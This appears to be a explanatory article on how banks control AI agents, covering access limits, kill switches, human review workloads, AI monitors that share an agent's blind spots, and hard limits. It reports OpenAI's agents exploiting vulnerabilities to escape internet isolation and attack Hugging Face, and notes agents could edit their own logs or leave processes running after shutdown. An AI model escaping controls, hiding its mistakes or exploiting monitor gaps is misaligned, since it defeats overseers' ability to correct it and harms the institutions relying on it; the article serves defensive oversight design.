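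Comparing agents with employees is useful for managing their access. A bank gives a new clerk a login, access to certain files and a spending limit, and cancels all three when the clerk leaves. It can do the same for an agent. In November, one of Reuters' sources still described banks as treating agents more like employees, with defined credentials, permissions and limits.

The comparison with human staff is a poor guide to how an agent will behave. A treasury clerk told to "keep at least €10 million in the account" knows not to borrow overnight at 15% interest to do so, and could be fired for it. An agent might follow the instruction literally, and the bank can't deter it with disciplinary action. If the bank runs 50 copies of the agent, all 50 may make the same mistake on the same day, which 50 clerks probably would not.

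A clerk's good record also predicts future performance better than an agent's does. If a supplier updates the model or a programmer connects the agent to a new database, the agent's record describes only the earlier version. The bank should then test the agent again and lower its limits until it has a new record.

### What American banks did by November

In November 2026 Reuters reported that several large and mid-sized American banks were tightening controls on their own agents in response to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. The report relied mostly on unnamed people in banking and technology, and it named no bank that had adopted a particular measure.

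Four sources said that banks were limiting what their agents could access, for example by separating them from critical systems. Others described narrower credentials, test systems isolated from daily operations, and passwords and activity records that agents can't access. An agent that could edit its own log could hide its mistakes, perhaps unintentionally. Banks were also looking for ways to detect when an agent had started using an employee's login.

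One source said that banks were limiting how long agents could keep working, and another said that they were limiting how much work agents could do. A time limit alone is weak protection for payments, so the bank also needs to limit the total amount an agent can send. An agent that sent €3 million every ten seconds could move €540 million in half an hour, and Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A time limit is more useful for slower work such as research, where long sessions give agents more chances to drift from the task.

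Banks were also reviewing kill switches. Disconnecting an agent may not be enough, because it may have started other processes. If an agent scheduled 40 payments for midnight and staff shut it down at 6 p.m., the payments will still go out unless someone finds and cancels them. The banks therefore wanted their kill switches to identify any processes the agent had created.

A bank may also hesitate to switch off an agent whose work nobody else can do. Suppose an agent processes 900 loan applications a day, and the 15 remaining loan officers can each handle 20. A three-day shutdown would leave 1,800 applicants waiting. Managers who expect such a backlog may wait for more proof that something is wrong. One of Reuters' sources said banks were testing backup processes for functions such as loan processing, fraud detection and financial crime reviews. If these tests involve real staff and a realistic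 number of cases, they should make managers quicker to switch an agent off.

The sources said that no bank had been affected by an incident like the one at Hugging Face. This is reassuring but weak evidence that the controls work, since such incidents may be rare even without them. If 20 large banks each had a 5% chance of such an incident per year, there would be about a 71% chance that none had one in the four months from July to November.

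### Testing before launch and watching afterwards

American banks already had a routine for testing models. In 2011 two federal bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance on model risk. They told banks to have a model's design and assumptions challenged by people who had not built it, and to keep checking its results once it was in use. They wrote the guidance for models that turn data into estimates, such as the probability that a borrower will default.

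That routine only partly fits an agent. A lender can run a credit model on 100,000 old applications and compare its estimates with what happened. An agent chooses its own steps, so a record of its past steps may be a poor guide to what it will do next. Naresh Raheja, a consultant and former OCC official, told Reuters that deployed agents can behave in ways nobody saw during testing. He said banks were putting much more emphasis on monitoring agents after deployment.

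The FSB's draft suggested that staff who did not design an agent should monitor it and try to provoke it into breaking its rules. They should also watch for signs that it is accessing more information than its task requires. For instance, a treasury agent does not need to open customers' mortgage files, so a program could raise an alert the first time the agent tried to open one.

### Can people keep up?

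The FSB wants a person to approve an agent's riskier actions. The opposing argument is that agents act too quickly and too often for people to approve much of what they do, so banks should rely on hard limits and automated monitors instead. SAFR is partly based on this view. According to Rajah & Tann Asia, it addresses agents that work too fast for people to intervene in practice.

Asking people for approval more often can make them catch fewer errors. Suppose a bank's agents propose 20,000 actions a day, 20 of them harmful, and each review takes five minutes.

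| | Strict selection | Broad selection |
|---|---|---|
| Actions sent to reviewers | 200 | 2,000 |
| Harmful actions among them | 12 | 18 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 60% | 30% |
| Harmful actions stopped | about 7 | about 5 |
| Review time per day | 17 hours | 167 hours |

The figures are invented, but reviewers do seem to become less careful as requests pile up, as the testers did in Anthropic's study of coding agents. The bank could avoid some of this decline by hiring more reviewers and giving each fewer cases, but that would cost more.

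*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the August 2026 paper mentioned earlier, does not fit neatly on either side. It recommends that people supervise costly or irreversible actions as they happen rather than rely on reviews of finished work. In the treasury example, the manager might look at the agent's plan at noon, when she still has time to question the forecast, instead of receiving a finished transfer at 2 p.m.

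The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans. SAFR sends some actions to a person, and the FSB does not ask for approval of every action. They differ mainly over which actions need a person's approval and how far to trust software with the rest.

### What oversight costs

According to an estimate attributed to the consulting firm McKinsey, human oversight makes up 70–75% of one banking agent's variable costs. If those costs are $10 per case, oversight accounts for $7 to $7.50. Halving it would save at least $3.50 per case, compared with at most $1.50 from halving all the other variable costs. A bank that wants to cut costs will therefore look at oversight first.

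The estimate concerns a single agent, so it is a poor guide to what other banks spend. It also does not show that the oversight is excessive. If an employee used to do the same work for $30 per case, the bank saves $20 even after paying for the checks. Oversight's share of the cost also rises whenever AI becomes cheaper. If oversight costs $7 and everything else falls from $3 to $1.50, the share rises from 70% to 82%, although the reviewers are doing the same work.

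The cost per case also leaves out the losses that reviewers prevent. If a reviewer stops a $50,000 error once in 2,000 cases, each $7 review prevents an average of $25 in losses.

Firms that avoid AI may also become less competitive and worse at detecting cyber threats, according to the FSB's final report, as quoted by PYMNTS.

### Monitors that share the agent's mistakes

A second AI system could watch the agent and stop it or alert someone. The Asian Banker read the FSB's June draft as pointing banks in this direction, and part of the draft supports that reading. The FSB wrote that monitoring may need to be continuous or done by AI, and that AI-in-the-loop oversight may become warranted as firms use more AI. But the FSB also said that the firm and its people remain accountable, and its final advice leans more towards human approval.

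The main weakness of an AI monitor is that it can fail in the same cases as the agent. Suppose a bank tests its monitor with 1,000 bad payments and the monitor catches 900. The agent would reject 950 of the same payments and propose the other 50. If the two systems' mistakes are unrelated, the monitor should catch about 45 of those 50. But if both run on the same model, all 50 could be among the 100 that the monitor missed. It would then catch none of them, despite its 90% test score.

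This is an extreme case, and real systems probably fall somewhere in between. In one small example, Anthropic's two shop agents, which ran on the same model, both welcomed the illegal onion contract. A bank should therefore test its monitor on errors the agent has made rather than on errors testers invented.

Using another company's model as the monitor might help, but both models may have learned from similar text, and both could miss the same forged invoice. Giving the monitor different information would probably help more. If the agent reads a supplier's account number from an invoice, the monitor could compare it with the number that the bank confirmed by telephone last year. A simple program can make that comparison without a language model, and persuasive text can't make it ignore a mismatch. This is a good reason to use rules wherever a rule can express the danger.

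Some dangers are hard to express as rules. A rule-based program can detect that a loan exceeds a limit, but not that an agent's summary of a 60-page contract omits a crucial clause. An AI monitor may be the only affordable way to check thousands of such summaries. People could then read a random sample of the summaries, including some that the monitor has passed, to learn what it misses.

Banks that rely on the same few models could also make the same mistake together. The Asian Banker reports the FSB's warning that shared models and data could push institutions towards similar behaviour and worsen a downturn. For example, treasury agents at 15 banks might read the same rumour about a sixteenth bank and each withdraw €5 million from it within a minute. If every transfer were within its own bank's limit, all 15 banks' checkpoints would approve them, and the sixteenth bank would lose €75 million.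 A checkpoint like SAFR's monitors only one bank's agents, so a central bank or payment network would be better placed to notice the pattern.

### How much evidence there is

Hard limits are the oldest safeguard and the one with the best evidence. They have restrained ordinary trading software for years, and in 2022 Citigroup's automatic controls stopped or suspended about 94% of its mistaken $444 billion order. A cap on transfer size should work just as well for transfers proposed by an AI agent, because the cap does not depend on how the agent reached its decision.

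However, a hard limit is also software, and a capable agent may find a way around it. In July, OpenAI's models exploited software vulnerabilities to get past controls that should have isolated them from the internet. OpenAI said it was testing them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, and a treasury agent has no obvious reason to attack its own bank. Still, the incident shows that banks should not rely on a single barrier. Keeping an agent's passwords, logs and limits on separate systems makes it less likely that one vulnerability will expose all three.

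There is little evidence of how well SAFR as a whole works. Fintech News Singapore reports that the white paper includes examples from Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, OCBC and Bank of Singapore, and Manulife. The variety of firms able to use the framework suggests that it is practical. Rajah & Tann Asia mentions greater efficiency and less friction in the payment and treasury examples, but neither shows whether the checkpoint stops bad payments. The FSB likewise included the case studies in its draft to illustrate its practices, not to measure their effect.

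The FSB's draft also suggested looking for reviewers who approve everything. This is sensible, but the approval rate alone can't identify a careless reviewer. Someone who approves 995 of an agent's 1,000 proposals may have caught all five of its errors or only five of 50. Planted cases, like those suggested earlier for financial crime checks, would show which is true. The bank would have to block those cases from taking effect.

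The bank could also send the planted cases through the rules alone, the rules with an AI monitor, and the rules with a person, and compare what each arrangement stops. With only 20 cases, a safeguard that stops 16 is not clearly better than one that stops 13, so the bank would have to repeat the test over several months or share results with other banks. The FSB's draft already encourages firms to exchange information about AI incidents and near misses.
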